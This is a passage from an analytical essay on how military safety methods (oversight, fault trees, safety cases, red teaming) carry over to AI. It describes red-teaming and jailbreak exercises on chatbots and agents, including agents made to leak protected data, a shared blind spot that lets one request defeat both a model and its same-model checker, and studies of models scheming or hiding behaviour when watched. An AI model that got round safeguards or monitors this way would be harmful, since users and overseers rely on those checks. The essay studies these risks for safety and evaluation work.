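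The similarities between the two texts are poor evidence that Article 14 has a military lineage. Stop buttons, for example, were used on factory machinery as well as on Sheridan's undersea arm.

### How well supervisors do

Experiments show how much wrong AI advice can affect even trained people. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

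Doctors with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered set averaged 73.3 percent. Because three of the six recommendations were the same for both groups, most of that gap presumably came from the other three. If all of it did, the loss on those cases was about 23 percentage points. The doctors had far more time than a Patriot crew, and more freedom, because they could use other sources and did not have to follow the model.

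The trial was small and used written cases, so there was no patient who could contradict the diagnosis. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone. Still, it is some evidence that a course on AI's limits is not enough to make someone a reliable check on AI's output.

Supervising an AI agent through a long task differs from judging one recommendation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised its programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

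On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, these users were moving from level 5 toward level 6. They may have become complacent, or sensibly decided to stop approving trivial steps and save their attention for the ones that matter. Interruption rates cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not measure how many harmful actions the users missed. A better test would be to plant known errors in the agent's work, as Qazi and colleagues did with the doctors' recommendations, and count how many the users caught.

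### More than one operator and one machine

SAGE had many people in the loop, unlike the usual picture of one person, one machine and one decision. Its direction centers had large staffs and exchanged data with neighboring centers, so that an aircraft leaving one sector would appear on the screens of the next. Licklider was also interested in teams, and cited laboratory experiments in which operators who coordinated informally around a large shared display had important advantages over operators at separate consoles.

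By 2003 Patriot had much better computers, but the Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone." Patriot, radar planes and Navy ships could not reliably combine their tracks of the same aircraft. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Each crew was watching its own system, and nobody could reliably see how the systems would affect one another.

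Civilian AI agents could create the same problem in an office. If one employee supervises 20 agents and each asks for approval every ten minutes, a request arrives every 30 seconds on average, half the time the Patriot crew had. Two agents might also make changes that are harmful only in combination, such as when one deletes old files while another is moving the only backup. To see the danger in the second request, the employee would have to remember the first.

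The Tornado's crew did not operate the system that killed them, but they might have prevented the accident if they had known their transponder was faulty. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check with controllers after each takeoff. These measures would inform aircrews as well as missile operators.

A job applicant is in a similar position when a company uses software to rank candidates. Article 14 provides for human oversight of the software, but the overseer usually works for the company and sees the applicant only as an entry in a list. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, which may help applicants who know to ask.

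It would help less with a diffuse harm. Suppose the software ranks older applicants slightly lower than it should, and a recruiter reviews the rankings one at a time. Each ranking could look reasonable, and the disadvantage would show up only in a comparison across hundreds of applicants. A stop button would not reveal it. A recruiter who read every application without software could miss the same kind of pattern, so the habit of reviewing decisions one at a time need not have come from the military. The company would have to assign someone to compare the outcomes, with access to the applicants' ages and the authority to change the software.

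## Missile programs, hazard analysis and the safety case

Hazard analysis takes place while engineers can still change the design, whereas an operator with a stop button can deal with a fault only once it appears. American weapons programs developed much of hazard analysis to prevent accidents with their own equipment, such as a mistaken missile launch. If AI researchers learned from military work to think mainly about enemies, they should also have learned from hazard analysis to think about accidents with their own systems.

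### Failure modes on a worksheet

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. An engineer lists the ways each part could fail, called its failure modes, and works out how each would affect the rest of the system. A valve, for example, can stick open or stick shut, with different results. In *The Evolution and Practical Applications of Failure Modes and Effects Analyses*, an Air Force survey of sixteen such techniques, Dussault (1983) writes that equipment after the Second World War became more advanced faster than it became reliable. The usual worksheet had 8 to 15 columns for details such as a failure's cause, its effects, how to detect it and what might correct it.

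According to the standard account, given in IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, the US military developed FMEA in the 1940s and set it down in 1949 as procedure MIL-P-1629. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, also starts from 1949 but notes that authors disagree about the year and organization in which FMEA originated. *FMECA for C4ISR Facilities*, a manual for command and communications sites, credits NASA, which did not exist until 1958. The cover of the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) lists standards from 1974 and 1977 as its predecessors and does not mention the 1949 procedure. This omission doesn't disprove the standard account, since such a cover lists only the documents that the new one replaces.

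The Pentagon's part in spreading the method is clearer, since by 1977 the Air Force required an FMEA for every major purchase. Yet *A Study of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Potts, 1977), a thesis by an Air Force captain, reports finding no military standard, manual or pamphlet that explained how to do one. Potts had spent about 18 months on interviews and a review of more than 700 publications, though he evidently missed the 1974 standard for ships. Contractors relied on company practices developed by trial and error.

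Potts explained that the analyst assumes the system has failed and then proposes a way it could have happened, called the failure mode. AI researchers now use the phrase for any characteristic way a model goes wrong, such as inventing a source. They may not have taken it from the armed forces, because the method had long since spread to makers of cars and computer chips. In AI, the phrase no longer implies a nearly complete list of possible failures, which an engineer can write for a valve but nobody has for a language model.

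A failure analysis method designed for hardware does not necessarily prioritize sudden disasters over diffuse harms. In the version that IEEE describes, analysts rate each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings to decide what to work on first. A catastrophic failure that is very rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 1 × 2 = 20. A slight slant in a chatbot's news summaries might score 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, because it happens constantly and hardly anyone notices. Multiplying the ratings gives diffuse harms more weight than ranking by severity alone would, although the ratings are rough judgments and analysts have to think of a harm before they can rate it.

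### The Minuteman fault tree

FMEA considers one failure at a time, so it can miss two faults that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a single unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Ericson (2000), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories with developing the technique for the Air Force around 1961. They were studying the launch controls of Minuteman, a nuclear missile kept ready in underground silos.

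The Bell report is dated September 15, 1962. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, adopted its method for a later version of the whole weapon system. The company's contract required it to calculate the probability of an inadvertent launch. In the plan's example, that meant at least removing the silo cover and igniting the first stage. Boeing divided the possible causes into three branches:

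- A fault starts the final launch sequence from its beginning, and the sequence then runs as designed.
- Random failures produce the launch steps without any command.
- A fault enters the sequence partway through, after random failures have already completed the steps it skipped.

Any one of the three branches is enough to cause a launch, so they meet at an OR gate. Faults that must be present together meet at an AND gate. If the faults are rare and independent, the analyst can estimate the probability of a launch by working up the tree, adding probabilities at each OR gate and multiplying them at each AND gate.

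Boeing simplified the problem with ground rules. Analysts were to assume that failures happened at random and to begin with a system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated." The second rule was a written instruction that largely excluded design mistakes from the calculation. The motive seems to have been to make it possible to do the calculation at all, which a civilian engineer would also have wanted.

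According to Ericson, Boeing began using fault trees for commercial aircraft in about 1966. The nuclear power industry adopted them in the 1970s and the chemical industry in the 1980s. Meanwhile the Department of Defense made safety analysis a general requirement for its contractors. MIL-STD-882, listed as NPFC's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1969), set uniform requirements for safety programs and covered aircraft, ships, vehicles, missiles and munitions. The department replaced it with a revised edition, *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977).

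### Two safeguards with one weakness

The failure probabilities calculated at an AND gate are reassuringly small but can be badly wrong. Suppose a system has two safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 uses. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 uses (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause they share, such as a common power supply. That cause disables both safeguards in 0.001 of uses. Each also fails separately in the remaining 0.009. The chance of losing both is then

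0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081

or about once in 925 uses, nearly eleven times as often as the first calculation suggested. (A tiny correction for overlap does not change the result.) Each safeguard is exactly as reliable as before.

Boeing warned in its plan that when the same failure appears in two branches that meet at an AND gate, multiplying the branches' probabilities always makes the final probability too small. The table shows how hard it is to compensate for a shared cause by other means.

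| Safeguards | All fail together |
|---|---|
| Two, fully independent | once in 10,000 uses |
| Two, with a tenth of each one's failures shared | once in 925 |
| The same two, with separate failures halved | once in 980 |
| The same two, with shared failures halved | once in 1,721 |
| Three, all subject to the same shared cause | once in 999 |

A third independent safeguard would have reduced the risk to one in a million. With the shared cause, it achieves almost nothing.

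AI developers can easily create this problem. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and has a second copy of the same model check every answer. If the model does not know that an obscure trade name refers to a poison, the chatbot may answer and the checker may approve. The shared portion could be much larger than a tenth, since both copies learned the same things from the same text. A checker from another company would probably help, but it may have learned from many of the same web pages.

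Developers can measure the dependence by testing the checker only on answers the chatbot should have refused to give. In the example with a tenth of failures shared, a checker that misses 1 percent of dangerous requests overall would miss about 11 percent of those the chatbot had already got wrong. That figure applies only to ordinary use. Someone who finds a request that defeats both copies can send it repeatedly, so Boeing's assumption of random failure no longer holds.

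### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to analyses that look mainly for broken parts, because accidents can also come from interactions among parts that all work as designed. She and her colleagues developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem and is used to identify how a command could be unsafe in its context.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to a software tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. One hazard it identifies is that the tool could email a report while validation errors remain unresolved. This can happen even if the part that checks the report and the part that sends it both work perfectly, because no rule makes the second wait for the first.

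The STPA handbook has four steps, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains. For the email problem they would go roughly as follows:

1. The analysts name the loss they want to prevent. Here, an engineer relies on a faulty report and approves an unsafe design.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. The tool's main program orders the report to be sent, and the checking software returns a list of errors.
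3. They consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, present when it should not be, badly timed, or of the wrong duration. Sending the report before the errors are resolved is a case of bad timing.
4. They look for reasons why this might happen. Perhaps the list of errors arrives late, or the main program never reads it.

The result is a requirement that someone resolve the errors before any report leaves the tool. The same analysis found that the tool might fail to log a call to the language model, or might mix results from two versions of the model without anyone noticing. An engineer who asked only which parts could break might miss all of these problems.

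Leveson's objection fits Boeing's ground rules but is less fair to the military tradition as a whole. Ericson's fault trees include "command faults," in which a component works correctly but at the wrong time because it received a command to, as when a person leans on the wrong button and a bridge opens. Dussault describes sneak circuit analysis, a search for design errors that let current flow the wrong way or make a display misleading. Defense engineers had therefore noticed that a system could go wrong without a broken part. STPA starts from such cases, and its diagrams can include people and organizations as readily as circuits.

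The method is laborious, so researchers want language models to help with the third and fourth steps, which may save a great deal of time. But if a company uses the same model to run a system and to look for its hazards, a gap in the model's knowledge could cause a failure and also make the analysis miss it.

### The British safety case

Because a list of hazards does not show that anyone has dealt with them, many industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Regulations of 1992 required offshore oil and gas operators to produce them. The approach later spread to other fields, including health care and high-rise buildings.

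In such a regime, the regulator sets a goal and the company must argue that it has met that goal. British law often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable," which means a company may stop making improvements only when the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies. The company must keep the argument up to date from the first design until it retires the system.

Defense had a large part in this history, though it doesn't seem to have come first. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams to link claims to evidence. One of the papers that introduced safety cases to AI developers, by Buhl and colleagues, took its definition from the Ministry of Defence. This documents a military source for the wording, but civil nuclear regulation had used the idea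 decades earlier.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, the policies that govern when they may release a more capable model. The British government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since published outline arguments, including one for the claim that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks.

Developers have been slower to adopt hazard analysis, which normally comes before the safety case. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that all the leading companies had published safety frameworks, but none described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards. He tried STPA on a published safety case outline and concluded that it could find causes that a less organized search might miss. Without a structured search, a safety case can be convincing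 about every hazard it covers and still omit an important one.

### One AI safety case, step by step

Feakins and colleagues offer a worked example for an advanced general-purpose model. Their main claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact." They break this claim down by two possible dangers: the model might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or it might only appear to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the argument must cover development, release and the period after release.

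Their treatment of the weapons risk shows how an engineer would reason from a hazard to a decision:

1. **Source.** The model's knowledge comes from its training text, which is too large for developers to remove every relevant passage.
2. **First reduction.** The developers use human feedback to train the model to refuse such requests. This works imperfectly.
3. **Second reduction.** They add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
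4. **Remaining risk.** A named person or organization, the risk owner, decides whether to accept what is left or pay for further measures.

An analyst would have to check whether the second and third steps could fail from a shared cause. Both train the same network, so a request that gets past one could easily get past the other. The paper's full argument also includes monitoring after release, which would add more protection if it relied on something other than the model's own judgment.

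The fourth step includes a less obvious decision about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Training on human feedback can increase this tendency, and Feakins and colleagues note that the risk owner may choose to accept the increase. Sycophancy could do diffuse harm to a very large number of users, so the developer would be accepting more of one kind of harm to reduce the chance of another. A good safety case at least records this trade-off and who agreed to it.

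Many AI safety cases define harm so narrowly that they would leave out smaller harms. The framework by Clymer and colleagues, on which the AI Security Institute has built, focuses on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal then becomes a hazard only when its consequences pass that threshold. Safety engineers have been broadening their definition of harm, which now sometimes includes psychological harm. The older methods did not require the narrow definition, so it looks like a choice by AI researchers worried about catastrophes.

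Fault trees may encourage a narrow view. They need a top event that has either happened or not, and Ericson recommends them only for the most serious hazards. A missile launch is an ideal top event. When a user gradually stops calling friends, there is no clear moment to use as the top event, though the analyst could choose a measurable limit, such as a certain rise in loneliness across many users.

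### Unknown failure rates

A more basic objection is that nobody knows how often a general-purpose model will fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power depend on stable designs, clear boundaries and known failure modes, all of which modern AI lacks. It proposes reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. Templates would make it easier to compare safety cases and spot gaps in them, but they cannot provide the missing failure rates.

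Earlier engineers also had weak numbers. Boeing had a catalog of failure rates for Minuteman's electronic parts, but told analysts to assume that a three-year rate would usually hold for ten years. In 1983 Dussault wrote that accurate failure data was hard to get. Potts wanted managers to rely on broad ranges instead of exact figures.

The difficulty is greater with AI because a measured failure rate applies only to one version of the model and one set of requests. An engineer can test a thousand identical resistors under the conditions they will meet in service. But a chatbot's users may ask it anything, their requests change as they discover new uses for it, and the developer may replace the model within months.

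Feakins and colleagues cite a result that illustrates this. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported that a training method called deliberative alignment cut scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims the developers did not intend, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The drop is good evidence that the training changed the model's behavior in the test situations. But it would be a mistake to enter 1 percent in a fault tree as the chance of scheming in real use, where the opportunities and incentives may be quite different.

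Feakins and colleagues accept that many numerical methods will work poorly for such models, and point out that safety engineers also reason without numbers. They mainly object that AI developers write the safety argument too late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. They think AI developers rely too much on tests of a finished model that find nothing wrong.

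Engine designers can usually explain why a blade has a certain shape and predict the effect of changing it. AI developers can document their choices of data and training, but they often cannot predict the resulting behavior, so their safety case has to rely more on tests. Recording those choices would still help, especially for finding shared causes of failure, because only the developer knows which safeguards came from the same data.

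The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries instead that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who must produce a convincing argument has a reason to stop investigating once it is convincing. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety," in which the document becomes a formality. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence throughout a project. Both could be right, since the outcome depends on whether a reviewer has enough access and authority to reject the argument.

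AI safety cases have also combined accidents and attacks, which engineers have traditionally covered in separate safety and security cases, even in defense. AI researchers often use "threat model," a security term, for what a safety engineer would call a hazardous event, even when a model goes wrong with no outside attacker. That term did not come from the accident methods of the missile programs. It suits deliberate misuse better than "hazardous event" does, because a person who wants the system to fail will keep trying until something works.

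## Red teaming, from war games to language models

A red team plays an opponent looking for a way to defeat a plan, or a critic asking whether the plan was worth adopting at all. A fault tree has no branch for an opponent who studies the safeguards and keeps trying to get past them. The practice passed from army war games to military computers, then to an Army school and to AI companies, and the weight given to each role changed on the way.

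### Prussian games and Cold War colors

Histories of red teaming usually begin with Kriegsspiel, the Prussian army's war game, but they give different dates for it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, write that the army adopted the game in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. This seems to merge a father's game with his son's. Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a civilian official, built his on a sand table in 1811 and presented a grander version to the king the next year. His son, a lieutenant, moved the game onto accurate maps in 1824, and Vego (2012), in *German War Gaming*, credits him with the first use of red and blue for the two sides. The army adopted the son's game. *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019) dates the royal edict ordering a set for every regiment to 1824, a few weeks after the generals saw a demonstration.

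Players wrote orders to an umpire, who moved the pieces and told each side only what its commander could have known. An officer therefore had to plan against an opponent who had his own aims and could hide his troops. The games were good practice for finding how an enemy might spoil a plan, but they did not make anyone question the plan's purpose.

Field Marshal Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff from 1891 to 1906, had his officers play war games mostly as Red, Germany's opponent. From 1897 he rehearsed an invasion of France through Belgium, and the games routinely ended with the French army surrounded. According to Vego, none of the games accounted for the political and economic consequences of marching through a neutral country, though some historians think Schlieffen knew the danger and misjudged the British. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, and Britain declared war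 the same day.

The RAND Corporation ran simulations for the American military during the Cold War in which red represented the Soviet Union and blue the United States. The term "red team" dates from about the early 1960s. Even then, red teams did not always play the enemy. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara assembled a red team and a blue team to examine which company should get an experimental aircraft contract.

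### Tiger teams

Time-sharing, which ARPA had funded at MIT's Project MAC, gave the military a new kind of target to test because it put several people's programs and data in one computer's memory at the same time. University designers made sure that one user's program could not overwrite another's, but worried much less about users reading each other's files. MacKenzie, a historian who co-wrote *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), used a university system in Edinburgh that still accepted four-letter passwords in the late 1980s and never required users to change them.

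The armed forces could not be so lax with classified files. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computing conference that programs, and by extension their users, "must be considered to be hostile." He pointed out that the memory protection then on the market often stopped programs from writing to restricted areas but not from reading them. This military assumption drew attention to a failure that civilians with similar machines were neglecting, and that could hurt ordinary people once their medical and bank records were stored on shared computers.

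RAND had by then done some penetration studies for the government, experiments in getting around the security controls of early time-sharing systems. In October 1967 ARPA organized a task force on the problem, chaired by Willis Ware of RAND. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), came out in February 1970, but the Pentagon kept it classified until October 1975, and RAND didn't reissue it for a wide readership until 1979. Most civilian engineers therefore learned its ideas secondhand, as parts of it gradually appeared in the technical literature.

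Military computer security began with a broader idea of danger than Peters's remark suggests. The task force counted accidental disclosure as a danger alongside deliberate penetration and physical attack, and it wanted computers to protect each user from interference by other users "or by the system itself."

The Air Force wanted remedies as well as a list of problems. Major Roger Schell commissioned a second study under the consultant James Anderson. The work took place between February and September 1972, according to the foreword to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. By then the military had tiger teams, groups of specialists with permission to break into a system. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that these teams had succeeded every time they tried to get around the controls of existing systems.

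Anderson's panel concluded that patching the flaws one by one was difficult, expensive and probably futile. It proposed an $8 million research program to move the security functions into a small core, called a security kernel, that engineers could check far more thoroughly than a whole operating system. The panel estimated that the inability to safely keep secrets of different classification levels on one machine cost the Air Force $100 million a year.

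The Air Force also tested its methods on Multics, a time-sharing system that had grown out of Project MAC and whose designers had taken security seriously. A team led by Schell and Paul Karger broke into it and reported in 1974 that it had weaknesses in its hardware, software and operating procedures. They still considered it much better designed than other systems of the time. They thought the Air Force could use it where every user had at least a Secret clearance, but not where some users had no clearance.

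The result of a war game played on a map depended on the umpire's judgment and on tables of likely losses, whereas a tiger team testing a real computer either got in or did not. A break-in proved that the system was insecure, but a failed attempt was much weaker evidence that it was secure, because the next team might try something else. Because their job was to break in, tiger teams also did not question the system's purpose.

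By the mid-1970s, IBM's research division, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and the Central Intelligence Agency were running penetration exercises of their own. The phrase "tiger team" was in use at least twenty years before the 1990s, the decade Majumdar and colleagues associate with such teams. They also credit the NSA with starting "red teams" for classified systems in the 1980s. If that is right, "red team" was a new name for an existing practice.

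### The school at Fort Leavenworth

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders had to explain why their planning had gone wrong. They had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and not foreseen how removing members of the ruling Baath party from public jobs could feed an insurgency. In response, the Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach officers to question their own side's reasoning. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) gives the founding year as 2004, UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook* gives 2005, and a U.S. Army web page (2014) gives 2006. The dates may mark different steps, such as the decision, the opening and the first courses.

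The handbook opens with a planning meeting in which colleagues with similar training agree on what they think the leader wants, the most junior person sees a problem but keeps quiet, and the plan fails. To prevent such failures, the school taught several dozen techniques. In one, officers think alone, then compare notes in pairs, then in fours, and only then speak to the whole group, so that the highest-ranking officer does not settle the matter early. In another, called the premortem, planners imagine that the plan has already failed and work out why.

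Before writing any code, a company could use a premortem to identify the risk that a lonely chatbot user will stop calling friends. Nobody would have to attack the chatbot to think of this, and the company could still change the design or drop the idea.

Alexandra Gerber, who served on the red team of US Central Command in 2012 and 2013, distinguishes red teaming from war games. A war game tests a plan against what an adversary might do, so a plan can do well in one even if it rests on a false assumption about allies or supplies. In 2013, Gerber's team challenged the assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

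Central Command's planners acknowledged the team's alternatives but did little with them. They had no procedure for writing a contingency plan without an order, no incentive to complicate their work, and no duty to show the alternatives to decision-makers. Gerber, who now works at RAND, proposes that red teams present their findings to commanders and that planners write down why they reject them. The two examples show that a correct criticism can have no effect, but a member of the team chose them, so they do not show how often its warnings were wrong.

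The Army closed the school in 2021. Coffee or Die, a magazine about military life, reported that the Army wanted the school's $2.5 million budget for other priorities. Garri Hendell writes in The Forge, an Australian defense publication, that the Army also removed the designated red team posts from its divisions in September 2025. According to Gerber, many commands dropped the teams that examined their own reasoning but kept "red cells" that imitate an enemy. The American military was making this change when AI companies began to use the term "red teaming" widely.

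### Crowdworkers, hackers and chatbots

AI developers took red teaming from cybersecurity, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, which at first looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that could fool a classifier. Once chatbots became the main product, red teams usually tested what they could get a model to write. Testers no longer needed to break into a computer, and people without technical training could take part.

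Anthropic published an early large study of this kind in 2022. It paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with its models and try to make them behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and continued from the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated how well the attack had succeeded. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's data among four widely used collections for testing language models.

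The study compared models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and four kinds of safeguard. Among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while size made little difference for the others. Models that wrote several replies and used a second program to pick the least harmful were the hardest to attack at any size, but often because they avoided the question. The rate of successful attacks alone would not distinguish a model that handles a sensitive subject well from one that refuses to discuss it.

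The workers chose their own topics, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks, so the data mostly reflect what those people thought to try. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, a problem the tiger teams did not have.

The best-known public exercise, co-hosted by the White House, took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Attendees tested eight language models from different companies. According to CSET, the tasks included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a math problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. The organizers later reported that 2,244 people had held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, including misinformation and human rights.

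Participants averaged almost eight conversations each, so someone who attended a single 50-minute session would have spent under seven minutes on each conversation. That is long enough to test whether a model leaks credit card numbers, but too short to reveal a harm that takes weeks of use to develop, whatever topics the organizers chose.

By 2025 red-team targets included AI agents. That spring the security company Gray Swan, with support from Britain's AI Security Institute, ran a public competition to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic settings. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 made an agent break its rules, for example by giving access to data it should have protected.

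That is about one success in 30 attempts, which may sound reassuring. But an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 tries would be

1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and some targets are harder than others. Still, the organizers found that nearly all the agents could be made to perform most of the forbidden behaviors within 10 to 100 attempts. So for a determined attacker, the success rate per attempt mostly indicates how long an attack will take.

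### Critics of the plan and students of the attacker

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies use red teaming to find flaws in models but have lost its original purpose, which was to challenge a plan from the start. They divide an AI system's life into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and want red teams at each. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do, because testing a finished model comes too late for these questions.

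The history supports only part of this argument. In the Prussian games and the main RAND simulations, red was the enemy. McNamara used the term more broadly, but systematic training in questioning one's own plans began only with the Army school, some forty years later. A 2017 book review from NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher, gives the most common meaning of red teaming as seeing a problem from an adversary's perspective. AI companies seem to have taken this older, more common meaning from cybersecurity, rather than adopting the Army school's version and then dropping it. They may still need someone to question their plans, but the case for that has to rest on its usefulness, not on this history.

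Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want AI red teaming to become more like the cybersecurity red teaming it came from. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages of a cyber exercise, such as agreeing on its scope and scanning the whole system for weak points, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. The two research communities seem to work largely separately, though published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private. CSET notes that Google and NVIDIA have described broader tests, including attempts to steal a model.

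Attackers don't have to observe that division. Suppose an office assistant can read its user's email. The model might resist every attempt to extract messages through conversation, while a bug in the surrounding software lets any employee open anyone's mailbox. A team that tested only the conversation would miss the bug and pass the system. Sinha and colleagues also want AI teams to adopt written rules of engagement, imitate known attackers realistically, and have an orderly way to report flaws to whoever can fix them.

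Some researchers reply that AI differs too much from other software, and that cybersecurity's procedures could impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Many weaknesses in AI models do lack a known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes a flaw in conventional software. Sinha and colleagues accept this, but point to old security problems that engineers could only contain. They advise building systems that stay safe even if the model fails. Anderson's panel reached a similar view of operating systems in 1972, when it gave up on patching and asked for a new design.

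The two proposals overlap more than their titles suggest. Both object to testing a model apart from the system around it, and Majumdar and colleagues also recommend learning from cybersecurity. They differ over how much a red team may question. A cyber red team takes the purpose of a system as given. If a hospital hired one to test a chatbot for sorting patients, the hospital would learn whether an outsider could manipulate the chatbot or steal records, but probably not that nurses already do the job better.

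Gerber's experience suggests why companies would find the critic harder to keep than the attacker. A transcript of a chatbot misbehaving is hard to dispute and usually leads to a task for an engineer. A critic who writes a memo arguing that the product rests on a false assumption is asking senior people to change their minds, often close to a deadline. A company could borrow Gerber's remedy and require managers to answer such a memo in writing before a release.

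### Threat models with and without an enemy

Cybersecurity also gave AI the term "threat model," a statement of who might attack a system, how, and why. The idea goes back at least to the 1967 conference where Peters spoke. Ware showed a diagram there of a shared computer's vulnerable points, and other authors copied it for years. Commercial software companies later made such analysis part of their work. In 1999 two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, wrote a widely used checklist of the ways an attacker might threaten a product.

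A threat model makes clear what a test covers. A chatbot that resists a bored teenager may not resist a criminal group that works at it for months, so calling the chatbot "secure" means little without naming the attacker. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often skip this step and attack without imitating anyone in particular. If they are right, AI testers adopted the attacker's attitude without much of the discipline that went with it.

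A 2022 review by researchers at DeepMind also uses "threat model" in the looser sense found in AI safety cases. Its threat models are routes by which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, most of them without any human attacker. Sinha and colleagues observe that in this kind of work the software itself becomes the adversary, and compare this to how security staff think about a disloyal employee.

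That comparison is useful for a model that hides what it is doing, because testers have to expect it to behave well while they watch. It is less useful for a model that flatters its users or makes unintentional mistakes, since there is no hidden plan to uncover. But DeepMind's researchers used a security term for dangers that have no attacker, so the term does not force people to look for one. Finding out whether military vocabulary narrows people's thinking therefore requires examining what they test as well as the terms they use.

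### Users who attack nothing

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design or use collections of test prompts. They conclude that the practitioners' idea of risk leads them to overlook who is using a system, in what setting and over how long an exchange. Drawing on earlier scholarship, they also argue that the usual view of a threat as someone trying to break the system sidelines harms such as stereotypes and the poor treatment of dialects. In their view, testers favor harms that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused a public scandal.

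Interviews are good evidence of how practitioners think, but they cannot measure how much harm the tests miss. The criticism also seems to conflict with CSET's view that AI red teaming had focused too much on bad answers and neglected hackers. Both criticisms can apply to a test in which people act like attackers but mostly try to extract offensive text.

Although red teaming assumes an attacker, red teams also test for bias and for harm to ordinary users. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three public exercises from late 2024 that several of them helped organize. One, run with the Singapore government, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and nine languages. Its organizers recruited people who knew the local norms, because a tester from one country may not recognize a stereotype that is obvious in another.

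Another exercise, for NIST, was open to anyone over 18 living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They worked on three applications: a meal planner that might give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser that might get facts wrong, and a film guide that might reveal spoilers. These failures could occur in everyday use, but participants were told to produce as many of them as possible. The 30 highest scorers became the pool for a later exercise at a security conference, though people who are good at causing failures may not represent ordinary users well.

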